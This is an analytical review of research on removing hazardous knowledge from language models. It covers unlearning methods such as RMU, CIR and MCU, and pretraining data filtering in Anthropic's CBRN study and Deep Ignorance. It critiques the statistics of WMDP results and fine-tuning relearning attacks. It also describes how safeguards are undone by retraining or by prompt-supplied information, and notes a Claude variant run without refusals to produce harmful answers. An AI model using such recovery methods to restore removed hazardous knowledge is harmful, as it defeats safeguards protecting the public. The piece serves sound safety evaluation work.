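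In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that recovery tests can supply the information they are meant to detect. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on some multiple-choice questions about 200 invented authors. The dataset is newer than the model, so the model had no earlier training on these authors. Its accuracy still improved on held-out questions, so the questions must have had patterns in common. The paper describes the questions as being about different people, but there are ten per author. Unless the training and held-out questions covered different authors, some of the gain could come from facts the model learned about the same authors during fine-tuning.

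Feng and colleagues make a similar case against tests that put an optimised piece of text in front of every question. They estimate that the text in one published test could hold about 1,500 bits of information, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 needed to specify the answers it brought out. That capacity does not prove that the text contained the answers. To show that such a text can carry answers, they optimised one on a model they had first trained on the test questions. That text raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

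The split-facts design answers much of this objection, because the retraining material contains no held-out answers. Deeb and Roger also checked for shared patterns by taking a model that had never seen the invented birthdays and retraining it on some of them. Its highest score on the rest was 31.2%, about six points above chance, which is far too little to explain a return to nearly the original accuracy.

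That check covers only the birthdays, but the case against RMU rests mainly on real facts, and the evidence is weakest for WMDP. A later study, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025), found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which retraining raised accuracy, against 14% of the others. A model could learn from one group of questions to pick the longest option and then do the same on another group, even if the facts in the two groups are independent. Running the same check on WMDP would require a model that never learned the material, and a filtered model is the obvious candidate. The dates in Years presumably leave less room for this shortcut, and the recovery was just as clear on that dataset.

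Feng and colleagues also found that recovery depends on the answer format. With the optimised text, an unlearned model scored 53.9% on WMDP biology when it chose a letter, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Some models showed a similar gap after fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tested with multiple choice only, so they showed that models could again recognise the right answers, which still requires stored knowledge when the answer is an arbitrary date. They did not show that models could produce the answers unaided, which matters to anyone worried about misuse. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results in several formats and estimating how much information the test itself supplies.

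### Newer methods that pass the test

Sondej and Yang argue that older unlearning methods are easy to reverse because they damage parts of the model that many facts share. When they made a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France, its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain weakened 84% as much. Retraining on other facts can then repair the shared parts, which also brings back the forgotten facts. Their method, CIR, filters out patterns common to many texts before changing the model, so that the change targets what is specific to each fact. They also stop unlearning once the model's loss on general text has risen by 0.1%. In 50 runs, retraining reversed only the unlearning done after the loss had risen past a threshold of that size.

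They report that on WMDP biology, CIR lowered post-retraining accuracy 80 times as much as Circuit Breakers, the best older method they tried, which O'Brien and colleagues also compared with filtering. The ratio is so large mainly because Circuit Breakers barely lowered accuracy, so the scores themselves are more useful. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran the split-facts test on Llama 3.1 8B with RMU, CIR and their own addition, MCU. CIR here includes MLP Breaking, a companion technique that disrupts the parts of the network thought to store most facts. The arrows run from held-out accuracy after unlearning to accuracy after retraining.

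| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.0% | 57.6% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 26.7% → 49.8% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| CIR with MCU | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 31.6% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

RMU fails again, though slightly less badly in biology than the 88% figure suggests. The combined method ends close to chance on all three datasets and lowers the model's MMLU score by little more than a point. So unlearning methods no longer all fail this test. However, the WMDP samples are small. Xiao and colleagues used the filtered pool from Sondej and Yang, which has fewer than 200 biology questions, and held out a fifth of them. With fewer than 40 questions marked right or wrong, the standard error near chance is at least 7 points (own calculation), so the test could miss a modest recovery.

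There is also a question about what passing means. Xiao and colleagues explain the older failures by noting that activations vary mostly along a few directions, which many texts share. Unlearning mostly changed those directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change. MCU works on the remaining directions instead. In their simplified theory, the share of the change along direction *k* that *T* steps of retraining reverse is about

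$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where σ*ₖ*² is the variance of the activations along that direction and *c* is a constant. Where the variance is small, recovery is slow. On this formula alone, slow recovery could just mean that the retraining stopped too soon, though the paper also argues that even unlimited retraining would not reliably restore these directions.

A bigger problem is that the test works by repairing what facts have in common, which the new methods are designed to leave alone. A method that erased each fact would pass, but so would one that hid each fact separately, a case that Deeb and Roger said their test could miss. The results are better evidence of removal than a low WMDP score, but they are consistent with the facts being either erased or hidden. Xiao and colleagues warn against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee, since they did not test every way of recovering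 knowledge.

Examining a model's internals only partly helps to show whether it has lost the knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 unlearning methods and found that methods with similar forgetting scores could change a model in very different ways. After RMU, one model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was about 10,000 times higher on the hazardous texts and unchanged on general ones. Missing knowledge alone is unlikely to cause such an increase, because a model that had never read a virology paper would still know English. But Ataee and Triantafillou caution that even a large internal change does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

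*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that unlearned models can suppress answers to particular forms of a question while keeping the underlying knowledge, and that every unlearning method it compared scored worse on a more comprehensive set of questions.

Other recent work retrains models on the forgotten material itself. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) did this with WMDP biology. Accuracy climbed back to 63% with NPO, an established unlearning method, but reached only 36% with a version that added the paper's protection. Such resistance to retraining is useful for making misuse harder, but it doesn't measure whether knowledge is missing, since a model that merely lacks the knowledge should be able to learn it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) included the comparison needed to interpret such results, a model that had never seen the material.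 On questions about invented authors, models unlearned with the paper's new method relearned more slowly than those unlearned with older methods, but not as slowly as the comparison model learned.

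## Anthropic's filtered models: a small difference measured near chance

Unlearning starts from a model that already has hazardous knowledge. In August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported an attempt to keep models from acquiring it, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from the pretraining data and trained models from scratch on the rest. They reported a 33% reduction on a test of harmful capabilities, with no significant loss on other tests. The reduction is probably real, but even the unfiltered model scored so close to chance that it is hard to say how much knowledge the filter removed.

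### How the experiment worked

Chen and colleagues used a classifier to score every document in the pretraining data for harmfulness, then removed those that scored above a chosen threshold. They compared each filtered model with an unfiltered baseline trained on the same number of examples, which required drawing the filtered model's data from a larger pool. A shortage of training text therefore can't explain a lower score, but the filtered model's training data included replacement documents that may not have been in the baseline's.

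The researchers tested for harmful knowledge with WMDP, including a few worked examples in each prompt. They used biology and chemistry questions from MMLU as the closest control, because a filter that removed too much would probably damage that knowledge first. They also tested the models on MMLU as a whole, mathematics, prose and code.

Anthropic reported every result relative to the baseline, with 1 meaning no change. For multiple-choice tests, it divided the filtered model's chance-corrected score by the baseline's. For prose and code, it subtracted the ratio of the filtered model's perplexity to the baseline's from 2. These scales are not equivalent. A score of 0.95 means a 5% increase in perplexity on prose, but a drop of only 0.4 percentage points in accuracy on WMDP (own calculation).

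### Thirty-three percent or 2.9 points

At the threshold Anthropic highlighted, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8.

Both figures are correct, but they give very different impressions. The filtered model got about 9% fewer questions right, or 106 fewer if the test was the whole of WMDP. "33%" sounds much larger, and a hurried reader may take it to mean a third fewer right answers. "2.9 points" sounds negligible, although the baseline was only 8.7 points above chance. The table compares the result with what Li and colleagues found when they applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, and with a hypothetical 2.9-point drop from Zephyr's starting score. The last two columns are the report's own calculations.

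| Case | Accuracy | Drop in points | Drop in chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, WMDP | 33.7% → 30.8% | 2.9 | 33% |
| RMU on Zephyr-7B, WMDP biology | 63.7% → 31.2% | 32.5 | 84% |
| Hypothetical small drop | 63.7% → 60.8% | 2.9 | 7% |

The relative figure is the better measure of the filter's effect, but only when given alongside the two accuracies. The filtered model kept two-thirds of the baseline's chance-corrected score. If both models knew some answers and guessed at random on the rest, the baseline knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered model about 8% (own calculation), so the filter reduced the knowledge but left most of it in place.

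### How certain the difference is

Chen and colleagues give both accuracies as ±0.4 points but do not say what the ±0.4 covers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes two kinds of error it could include: data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions, and prediction noise, which arises because the model may answer the same question differently if the prompt or random seed changes. Their variances add up to the total variance, and Wang argues that nobody can interpret an error figure without knowing which kind it includes.

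The ±0.4 looks too small to be ordinary sampling error. With one right-or-wrong answer to each of WMDP's 3,668 questions, the standard error of either score is about 0.8 points, and reducing it to 0.4 would take about 14,000 questions (own calculations). The ±0.4 may describe variation between repeated runs on the same questions, which would leave out the error from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question, which Miller recommends for some tests, could also have reduced the figure.

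The error of the 2.9-point difference matters more, and it depends on how often the two models get the same questions right. Wang found that on many tests the error of a paired difference is about as large as one model's error, which would be 0.8 points here. That may be optimistic, because two models so close to chance were probably guessing at most of the test, and pairing cannot cancel out blind guesses. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that the test was all of WMDP (own calculations).

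| Assumption about the two models' answers | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1.1 points | 0.8 to 5.0 points |
| The filtered model knows some of what the baseline knows, and both guess the rest independently | 1.0 points | 1.0 to 4.8 points |
| Wang's rule of thumb | 0.8 points | 1.4 to 4.4 points |

None of the intervals includes zero, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The size of the drop is much less certain. Even under the most favourable assumption, the 33% reduction has an interval of about 18% to 49% (own calculation).

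Chen and colleagues also do not say which WMDP subjects they used. More than half of the questions are about cybersecurity, which a CBRN filter does not target. If they used only biology and chemistry, the test had 1,681 questions, and the drop would no longer be statistically significant at the 95% level in an unpaired comparison. If they used all three subjects and the cybersecurity scores stayed the same, accuracy on the other two fell by an average of 6.3 points, and the published figure understates the filter's effect (own calculations).

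Sampling error also doesn't account for randomness in training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) evaluated the last 30 saved versions of models with about a billion parameters. Scores from a single training run spanned 1.7 points on a school-science test. That test isn't WMDP, but the range is more than half the drop Chen and colleagues reported. Retraining the same pair of models with different random seeds would show how much of the drop is repeatable.

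### A baseline with little to lose

Psychologists call it a floor effect when scores bunch up near the lowest value a test can give, which makes real differences hard to see. Here, removing all the relevant knowledge could have lowered accuracy by at most 8.7 points. A filter that removed a tenth of that knowledge would lower the score by 0.9 points, about the size of the sampling error.

A baseline this close to chance also makes it hard to detect what a good filter leaves behind. On 3,668 questions, a model must score about 26.4% to be distinguishable from guessing. A filter could therefore leave 16% of this baseline's chance-corrected score in place and still appear to have removed everything. With a baseline of 63.7%, it could leave less than 4% undetected (own calculations).

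The filtered model's 30.8% is well above that range, assuming a model with no relevant knowledge would score 25%. If such a model could score 28% by guessing from the options, the same two accuracies would represent a 51% reduction, or 78% if it could score 30% (own calculations). The published 33% reduction could therefore be too low. O'Brien and colleagues tested for this kind of guessing in a larger filtering study published the same month.

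The biggest problem with a weak baseline is that it leaves most of the subject untested. If the unfiltered model had learned roughly 12% of the answers, the experiment can't show whether the filter removed the sources of the other 88%, because the model didn't learn those answers even when trained on the sources. A more capable model might learn some of them from documents that the filter missed. Chen and colleagues describe the models in the main result only as medium-sized, and Heineman and colleagues warn that small experiments predict large models' results on only some benchmarks.

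A more sensitive measure than accuracy would help. Heineman and colleagues found that perplexity often separates models more reliably, since a model can get better at predicting text before it gets more questions right. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research company AE Studio with Anthropic, compared models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters by their loss on text. Larger filtered models fell further behind their baselines on virology, measured by the training needed to reach the same loss. This widening gap is good news for filtering, but it doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less, since they still predicted virology text better than smaller ones did.

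### One set of questions, used three times

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for comparing their classifiers, so they generated some. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals to answer WMDP questions, and labelled its answers harmful. They labelled the ordinary model's answers to MMLU biology and chemistry questions harmless. They then compared three filters by how much each lowered WMDP scores and how well it preserved scores on the MMLU science questions, and reported the best filter's results on those same tests.

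This is less serious than training on the test, because the researchers do not report training the classifier on the generated documents, and the models were still trained on real text. But the final score is not an independent check on the filter. A filter that recognised the topics in WMDP but missed other hazardous topics could do well at all three stages. WMDP also has no section on radiological or nuclear weapons, so the result provides little evidence about that half of the CBRN label.

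Choosing a filter and a threshold after seeing the scores also tends to exaggerate the effect. If ten equally good filters had scores that varied independently with a standard error of 0.4 points, the lowest score would be about 0.6 points too low on average (own calculation). Chen and colleagues could have avoided this by choosing the filter on one half of WMDP and reporting its score on the other half. Finding topics missing from both halves would still have required new questions from people who had not worked on the filter.

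The controls have a similar weakness. MMLU's science questions are at school and college level, while many WMDP questions are more specialised. A filter that removed all advanced biology, including harmless material, could lower WMDP scores without affecting MMLU scores. The researchers conclude that they can "effectively separate harmful from harmless data", but these two tests would not show whether the filter had done that or had only separated advanced science from basic science. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a later article about the work with AE Studio, acknowledges that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

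"No significant drop" on a control is also weaker evidence than it sounds. On a 750-question test, a loss of 2.9 points, the same as on WMDP, would not be statistically significant even by Wang's rule of thumb (own calculation). To show that filtering did no harm, the researchers would need to report the smallest loss each control could have detected.

### The classifier that looked best

Chen and colleagues tried six methods of finding harmful documents. The one that needed the least compute searched for names from a list of hazardous things. Another used a model trained on harmful text and looked for documents it predicted unusually well. The two best methods were a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples and Claude 3.5 Sonnet given a written description of what to flag.

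On the generated documents, the prompted Sonnet classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96, compared with 0.94 for the fine-tuned model. The F1 score combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags, and has a maximum of 1. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining corpus, so the researchers combined it with the fine-tuned classifier in a two-step filter.

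The two-step filter slightly raised the WMDP score compared with no filtering, while the fine-tuned classifier alone lowered it. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the generated ones, and that labelled examples may convey what counts as harmful better than a prompt does. Either could explain why the two-step filter did not lower the score, but a rise is harder to explain because deleting text teaches a model nothing. The rise may be noise, or the model may have learned something useful from the replacement documents.

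High scores on generated documents can also mislead because harmful documents are rare in ordinary text. A classifier that catches 94% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones has an F1 score of 0.94 on an evenly split test set. But if one document in a thousand is harmful, more than 98% of the documents it flags will be harmless (own calculation). A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful text through.

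The researchers also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched the intended topics. This is evidence against false alarms, but it cannot show what the filter missed. The record of what went into the training data therefore depends on a classifier whose errors on real text nobody measured.

### Fine-tuning left for later

Chen and colleagues did not test how much of the lost score fine-tuning the filtered models would restore, or how much a user could restore by supplying information in the prompt. They leave both questions to future work.

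Two later studies with Anthropic co-authors tested other filtered models. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million tokens of biology text to match the unfiltered baseline's loss, while a model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed 13 million. Removing medicine, chemistry and environmental articles as well raised the filtered model's figure only to 92 million. Roland and colleagues likewise found that filtering was robust to fine-tuning on the removed subjects, while a model treated with the unlearning method MaxEnt recovered to near the baseline.

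These results make it more likely that the 2025 filter prevented some learning rather than only suppressing knowledge. But both studies measured how well models predicted text, not whether they could answer questions about hazards. Roland and colleagues also had labels for the text they wanted to exclude, because they had built a separate dataset for each sensitive subject. When they hid half of the labels and treated the unlabelled text as general-purpose data, filtering removed much less of the capability than their method did. The 2025 filter had to find harmful documents in a corpus with no labels.

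## Deep Ignorance: separating knowledge from guessing

Chen and colleagues used a baseline with so little knowledge that a filter could lower its score by only a few points. O'Brien and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance* in the same month, August 2025, and their unfiltered baseline answered more than half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. The team came from EleutherAI (a research group that releases open language models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and presented the study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Their filtered models scored at chance when they could not compare the answer options, but about 9 points above chance when they could. The 9 points could come from leftover knowledge or from good guessing.

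### The models and the filters

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text. The last 50 billion contained more science, encyclopaedia articles and exam-style questions, a mixture the researchers chose partly to raise WMDP scores. They trained the baseline only until it reached 50% on the biology questions, and used the rest of their budget for filtering. The baseline is weak by current standards, since the four models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* scored between 78% and 86%. But it scored 28 points above chance, so filtering could lower its score much further than it could lower the score of Anthropic's baseline.

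To build the filters, the researchers started with 24,453 biology papers that WMDP's developers had assembled for unlearning. A language model picked technical terms out of about 15,000 of these papers, and the researchers kept 6,178 terms that were fairly specific to those papers. The strong filter deletes every document that contains two or more of the terms. The weak filter does the same in the first stage (500 billion tokens), but in the last stage (50 billion tokens) it sends flagged documents to a classifier, which keeps those it labels harmless. Both filters removed 8.4% of the documents in the first stage. In the last stage, the strong filter removed 9.4% and the weak one 5.0%.

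The researchers preferred deleting too much to deleting too little. Even the weak filter removed an encyclopaedia article about a basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short and a discussion among programmers about protecting code from reverse engineering.

Filtering had little effect on average general ability. Over four general tests, the baseline averaged 56.1%, the strong-filter model 55.5% and the weak-filter model 57.9%. On MMLU, the strong-filter model scored 1.7 points below the baseline and the weak-filter model 0.1 below. The weak-filter model's higher average comes mostly from a seven-point gain on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Deleting biology papers is unlikely to improve this skill, so much of the gain may be a chance difference between training runs. WMDP scores could vary by chance too, but chance is a less likely explanation when several filtered models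 show the same drop. O'Brien and colleagues tried all four ways of combining the two kinds of filtering across the two stages. All four models scored 6 to 9 points below the baseline on the questions that are hardest to guess, though the study had only one baseline.

### Answering without seeing the question

In a choice-only test, the model is given the answer options but not the question. Earlier researchers had trained models specifically for such tests, but *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) showed that language models could do well with only a few examples in the prompt. In 11 of 12 cases, they scored significantly higher than always picking the most common answer would have, and larger models tended to do better.

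O'Brien and colleagues gave three large models the answer options from WMDP's biology questions without the questions themselves. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right answer 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Always picking the longest option scores 46%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the questions. It scored higher without the questions than the baseline did with them.

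All three models guessed the same 405 questions correctly. O'Brien and colleagues set these aside because models could answer them using shortcuts, and called the other 868 the robust subset.

| Questions | Unfiltered baseline | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
| The 405 open to shortcuts | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% |
| The 868 in the robust subset | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |

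The two parts of the strong filter's column imply an overall score of 39.3% (own calculation), slightly different from the one listed. The baseline's robust score also varies between 42.97% and 43.55% across the paper's tables. These differences amount to a few questions and are too small to matter here.

On the robust questions, the filtered models score 8.5 and 9.3 points below the baseline. The standard error of each gap is about 2.3 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gaps. The strong filter reduced the chance-corrected score by 46% on all the questions and 47% on the robust ones, while the weak filter reduced it by 42% and 51% (own calculations). Excluding the easily guessed questions lowered every model's score, but it did not much change the estimate that filtering removed about half of the baseline's above-chance score.

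### Nine points above chance

The other half is harder to interpret because the filtered models' scores of about 34% on the robust questions are too high for blind guessing. If each model answered some questions from knowledge and guessed blindly at the rest, the baseline answered about 24% from knowledge and the filtered models 12% or 13% (own calculations).

Some descriptions of the study leave this out. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in a blog post that their best filters reduced WMDP scores to "near-random chance", which fits their cloze results but not the multiple-choice scores in the table. A University of Oxford (2025) press release quoted co-author Stephen Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. That claim is too strong for a model that may know an eighth of the answers to a test of related knowledge.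 O'Brien (2026), the lead author, later worried that the paper had "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering". He was concerned that users can fine-tune a filtered model or put the missing information in a prompt, not that the scores were misread.

The residue may still be mostly guesswork, because the robust subset contains some guessable questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed a question only if all three large models guessed it correctly, so those that only one or two guessed remain. Llama 3.3, without seeing the questions, chose the right option for 696 of the 1,273, including all 405 of the removed questions. The other 291 are in the robust subset, so Llama 3.3 would score 33.5% there (own calculation). The filtered models scored about the same when they could see the questions.

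How much the filter removed therefore depends on the score that a model could get without the knowledge, which is the floor in this formula:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{baseline score} - \text{filtered score}}{\text{baseline score} - \text{floor}}$$

The table applies the formula to the robust questions, using blind guessing and each of the three choice-only scores as the floor (own calculations).

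| Assumed floor | Removed by strong filter | Removed by weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing, 25.0% | 47% | 51% |
| OLMo 2 32B without questions, 26.8% | 52% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Scout without questions, 28.7% | 59% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B without questions, 33.5% | 88% | 96% |

The test results fit both a filter that removed half of the tested knowledge and one that removed nearly all of it.

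Llama 3.3's score shows that a model can reach the filtered models' level by guessing, but not that the filtered models did so, since two models can get the same score by answering different questions correctly. Llama 3.3 also has ten times as many parameters, and nobody is known to have filtered its training data this way. If it used knowledge of biology to rule out options, 33.5% is too high a baseline for a model that never learned that biology.

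The floor may also be too low. O'Brien and colleagues chose the 405 questions because these particular models had guessed them correctly, so removing them took all of those successes out of Llama 3.3's total. Another model that was equally good at guessing would have missed some of the 405 and guessed more of the other questions correctly. If it had guessed 90% of the 405 correctly, it would score 38% on the robust subset (own calculation).

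The filtered models' own choice-only scores would be a much better floor, but the paper reports such scores only for the three large models. Anyone could run the missing test, since EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered* page describes a released collection of 18 models, including the baseline, and O'Brien and colleagues have published the questions with the likely shortcuts marked.

### Guesses that require knowledge

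Suppose a choice-only test offers the options Steinitz, Lasker, Euwe and Napoleon. A model with no knowledge of chess might pick Napoleon because he is the only emperor. A model that has learned that the other three were world chess champions might infer that the question is who never held the title, and so pick Napoleon. Both answer correctly, but only the second used the knowledge that the question was meant to test.

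*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for telling these cases apart. Three strong models reason about the options, choose an answer and then guess what the question was. Another model compares the guessed question with the real one. The tool reports a shortcut only when the models chose the right answer but guessed the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of the questions correctly from the options alone, but the tool counted only 6% as having shortcuts. The tool's judgements agreed with a human annotator's 82% of the time. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) also concludes that choice-only accuracy is not enough to show that a benchmark or a model is flawed.

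Balepur and colleagues did not include WMDP in the 12 benchmarks they audited, so we don't know how many of its 405 shortcut questions can be solved with superficial tricks and how many take informed inference. Picking the longest option scores 46%, so superficial tricks do work. But the filters also lowered scores on the shortcut questions by 24 and 17 points, more than on the robust ones. Removing biology papers should not affect a model's ability to notice which answer is longest. The baseline model must therefore have used something it learned from the removed text, either to answer the questions properly or to guess better. When O'Brien and colleagues discarded the shortcut questions, they also discarded some evidence of knowledge.

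The same reasoning applies to the residue. The filtered models were still trained on plenty of ordinary biology, which the filter was meant to leave alone, and could infer from it that some options make no sense. This might let them choose correctly among four options even if they couldn't answer the question without them.

### Scoring each answer on its own

Cloze scoring prevents the model from comparing answer options. O'Brien and colleagues corrected the scores for answer length and excluded 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, leaving 1,076.

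On this test, both filtered models score within the range that blind guessing would usually produce, 22.4% to 27.6% (own calculation). The table compares them with the baseline and four of the other open models the researchers tested.

| Model | Robust multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | 34.68% | 24.44% |
| Weak filter | 33.87% | 26.77% |
| Unfiltered baseline | 43.20% | 36.34% |
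| Gemma-3 4B | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 58.29% | 42.94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64.63% | 46.28% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 61.41% | 49.81% |

This is the best result for filtering in the study, but the test has a narrow range. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers nearly two-thirds of the robust questions correctly, but less than half in cloze form. Gemma-3 4B scores 9 points above the baseline on the robust questions but no better than it in cloze form. Cloze scoring evidently misses a lot of knowledge that a model can use when it sees the options.

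The baseline scores only 11.3 points above chance, which limits how precisely the test can measure the knowledge left after filtering. Allowing for sampling error in the filtered models' scores, the strong filter could have left up to 18% of that margin and the weak filter up to 39% (own calculations).

O'Brien and colleagues report scores in both formats for seven unfiltered models, whose margin above chance in cloze form is between 41% and 68% of their margin on the robust questions. If the residue in the two filtered models were the same kind of knowledge, both should have scored about 29% or more in cloze form. The strong-filter model fell short of that by about three standard errors, and the weak-filter model by little more than one (own calculations). This suggests that much of the strong-filter model's residue came from comparing options, but it leaves the weak-filter model's residue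 unexplained. The relation between the two formats may not hold for models with very little knowledge, because faint knowledge might be enough to pick an answer from a list but not enough to make it the most probable continuation.

Another experiment suggests the same thing. The researchers altered the models' internal activations to try to bring out correct answers. This was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but not on cloze questions. They suspect it gave the models a general way to guess among the options. If they are right, a large gain in multiple-choice accuracy does not have to come from knowledge hidden in the model.

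Which safeguard appears to work best also depends on the question format. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a trained model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. Circuit breaking produced slightly lower scores on the robust multiple-choice questions, while filtering produced slightly lower scores on the cloze version. But the circuit-broken models had learned the material in pretraining, and fine-tuning on unrelated text soon raised their scores again, so the lowest multiple-choice scores in the study came from models that still stored the knowledge.

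### Unfamiliar questions and false biology

A filter might also lower scores by removing exam-style text, so that the model never learns how to take a multiple-choice test. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the baseline and the weak-filter model on almost 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions from MMLU's training data, after removing any documents flagged by their list of terms. On the robust questions, the baseline rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the weak-filter model from 33.87% to 35.83%. Both gained about 2 points, so the gap between them stayed just under 10 points.

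Practice did not help the weak-filter model more than the baseline, probably because both had already seen millions of similar exercises in the last stage of training. If the weak-filter model had known the answers but struggled with the format, practice should have helped it more, so this result is good evidence against that explanation. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the filtered model's lower score is most likely due to "genuine ignorance". The check supports this explanation of the gap to the baseline, but it does not address why the filtered model still scores 9 points above chance.

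In a second experiment, the researchers expected that adding false biology to the training data would make a model more ignorant than only leaving out true biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP developers' papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other replaced so much of the content with school-level cell biology that it was close to nonsense. They then mixed these texts into the last stage of training for strongly filtered models.

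The false texts seemed to slightly slow the models' learning of the real material in later fine-tuning, at least on multiple-choice questions. On the other evaluations, the texts were more likely to raise scores than to lower them. O'Brien and colleagues had not expected this, since incorrect biology should not teach correct facts. They suspect that biology-themed text made the models familiar enough with the subject's concepts to exploit weaknesses in the tests.

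A less interesting possibility is that the rewriting left some true statements in place. The instructions for the subtler version told Claude to keep common knowledge intact, and thousands of rewritten papers are hard to check for surviving facts. But if the researchers' explanation is right, it matters beyond this experiment, because a filter removes a subject's vocabulary along with its facts. Part of the baseline's advantage over the filtered models could then come from knowing which terms belong together, which helps with guessing but is far from knowing how anything is done.

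### The filter and the test share a source

O'Brien and colleagues built their filters using a collection of papers that includes the sources for WMDP's biology questions. The filters therefore targeted the vocabulary of those sources, so a large drop in WMDP scores is weak evidence about the model's knowledge of hazardous topics that the collection does not cover.

The evidence for the filter's accuracy has the same limitation. In a trial on labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant papers, but those papers came from the same collection as the ones that supplied the terms. Deep Ignorance did not measure how well the filters performed on the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. Instead, it infers from the fall in WMDP scores that the filters caught enough, although the main reason for the test was to provide evidence that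 did not depend on the filters.

The problem is less serious than it sounds because the filters removed so much. In the first stage they removed about 35 million documents (own calculation), over a thousand times the number of papers in the collection. Since the list is broad enough to catch basketball reports, it probably also catches many documents on related hazards. However, this is an inference from the list's breadth, and nobody has measured what got through.

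O'Brien and colleagues included a second test, but it does not solve the problem. They had Claude generate 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the same collection, mainly to see whether filtered models could answer with the abstract in the prompt. The models largely could, but without the abstract they scored close to chance. That result is relevant to guessing because the instructions told Claude to avoid making the correct answer the longest. With this obvious cue discouraged, the filtered models did poorly even though they could compare options. However, the questions were also meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract, so the low score may partly reflect their difficulty.

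Later researchers have used the same combination of model, papers and test. *Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing what a model learned back to its training text, fine-tuned the strong-filter model mostly on the WMDP developers' papers. It then estimated which tokens had most improved performance on the robust questions. Retraining without the most influential tenth of the tokens raised the model's loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random tenth. Some passages in the training text evidently matter far more to the test than others, as one would expect if the developers wrote questions from them.

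## Deep Ignorance under fine-tuning: whether slow recovery shows missing knowledge

A filtered model that scores near chance might still store knowledge that it doesn't show under any question format. O'Brien and colleagues looked for such knowledge in the Deep Ignorance models by training them further. The usual reasoning is that stored knowledge comes back after a little training while missing knowledge has to be taught, so slow recovery is evidence that the model lacked the knowledge.

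This reasoning depends on the unstated assumption that the speed of recovery measures what a model has stored. But a model that has read a lot about draughts and nothing about chess may learn chess quickly because there is little left to teach, while one that has stored a lot about chess may recover it slowly because the safeguard is hard to undo.

### Ten thousand steps of biology papers

For the main test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP developers' biology papers. Each run lasted 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens, about 0.06% as many as in pretraining (own calculation).

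For comparison, Deep Ignorance applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered baseline. This is fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. A second version also disturbed the activations during this fine-tuning so that the safeguard would better withstand tampering.

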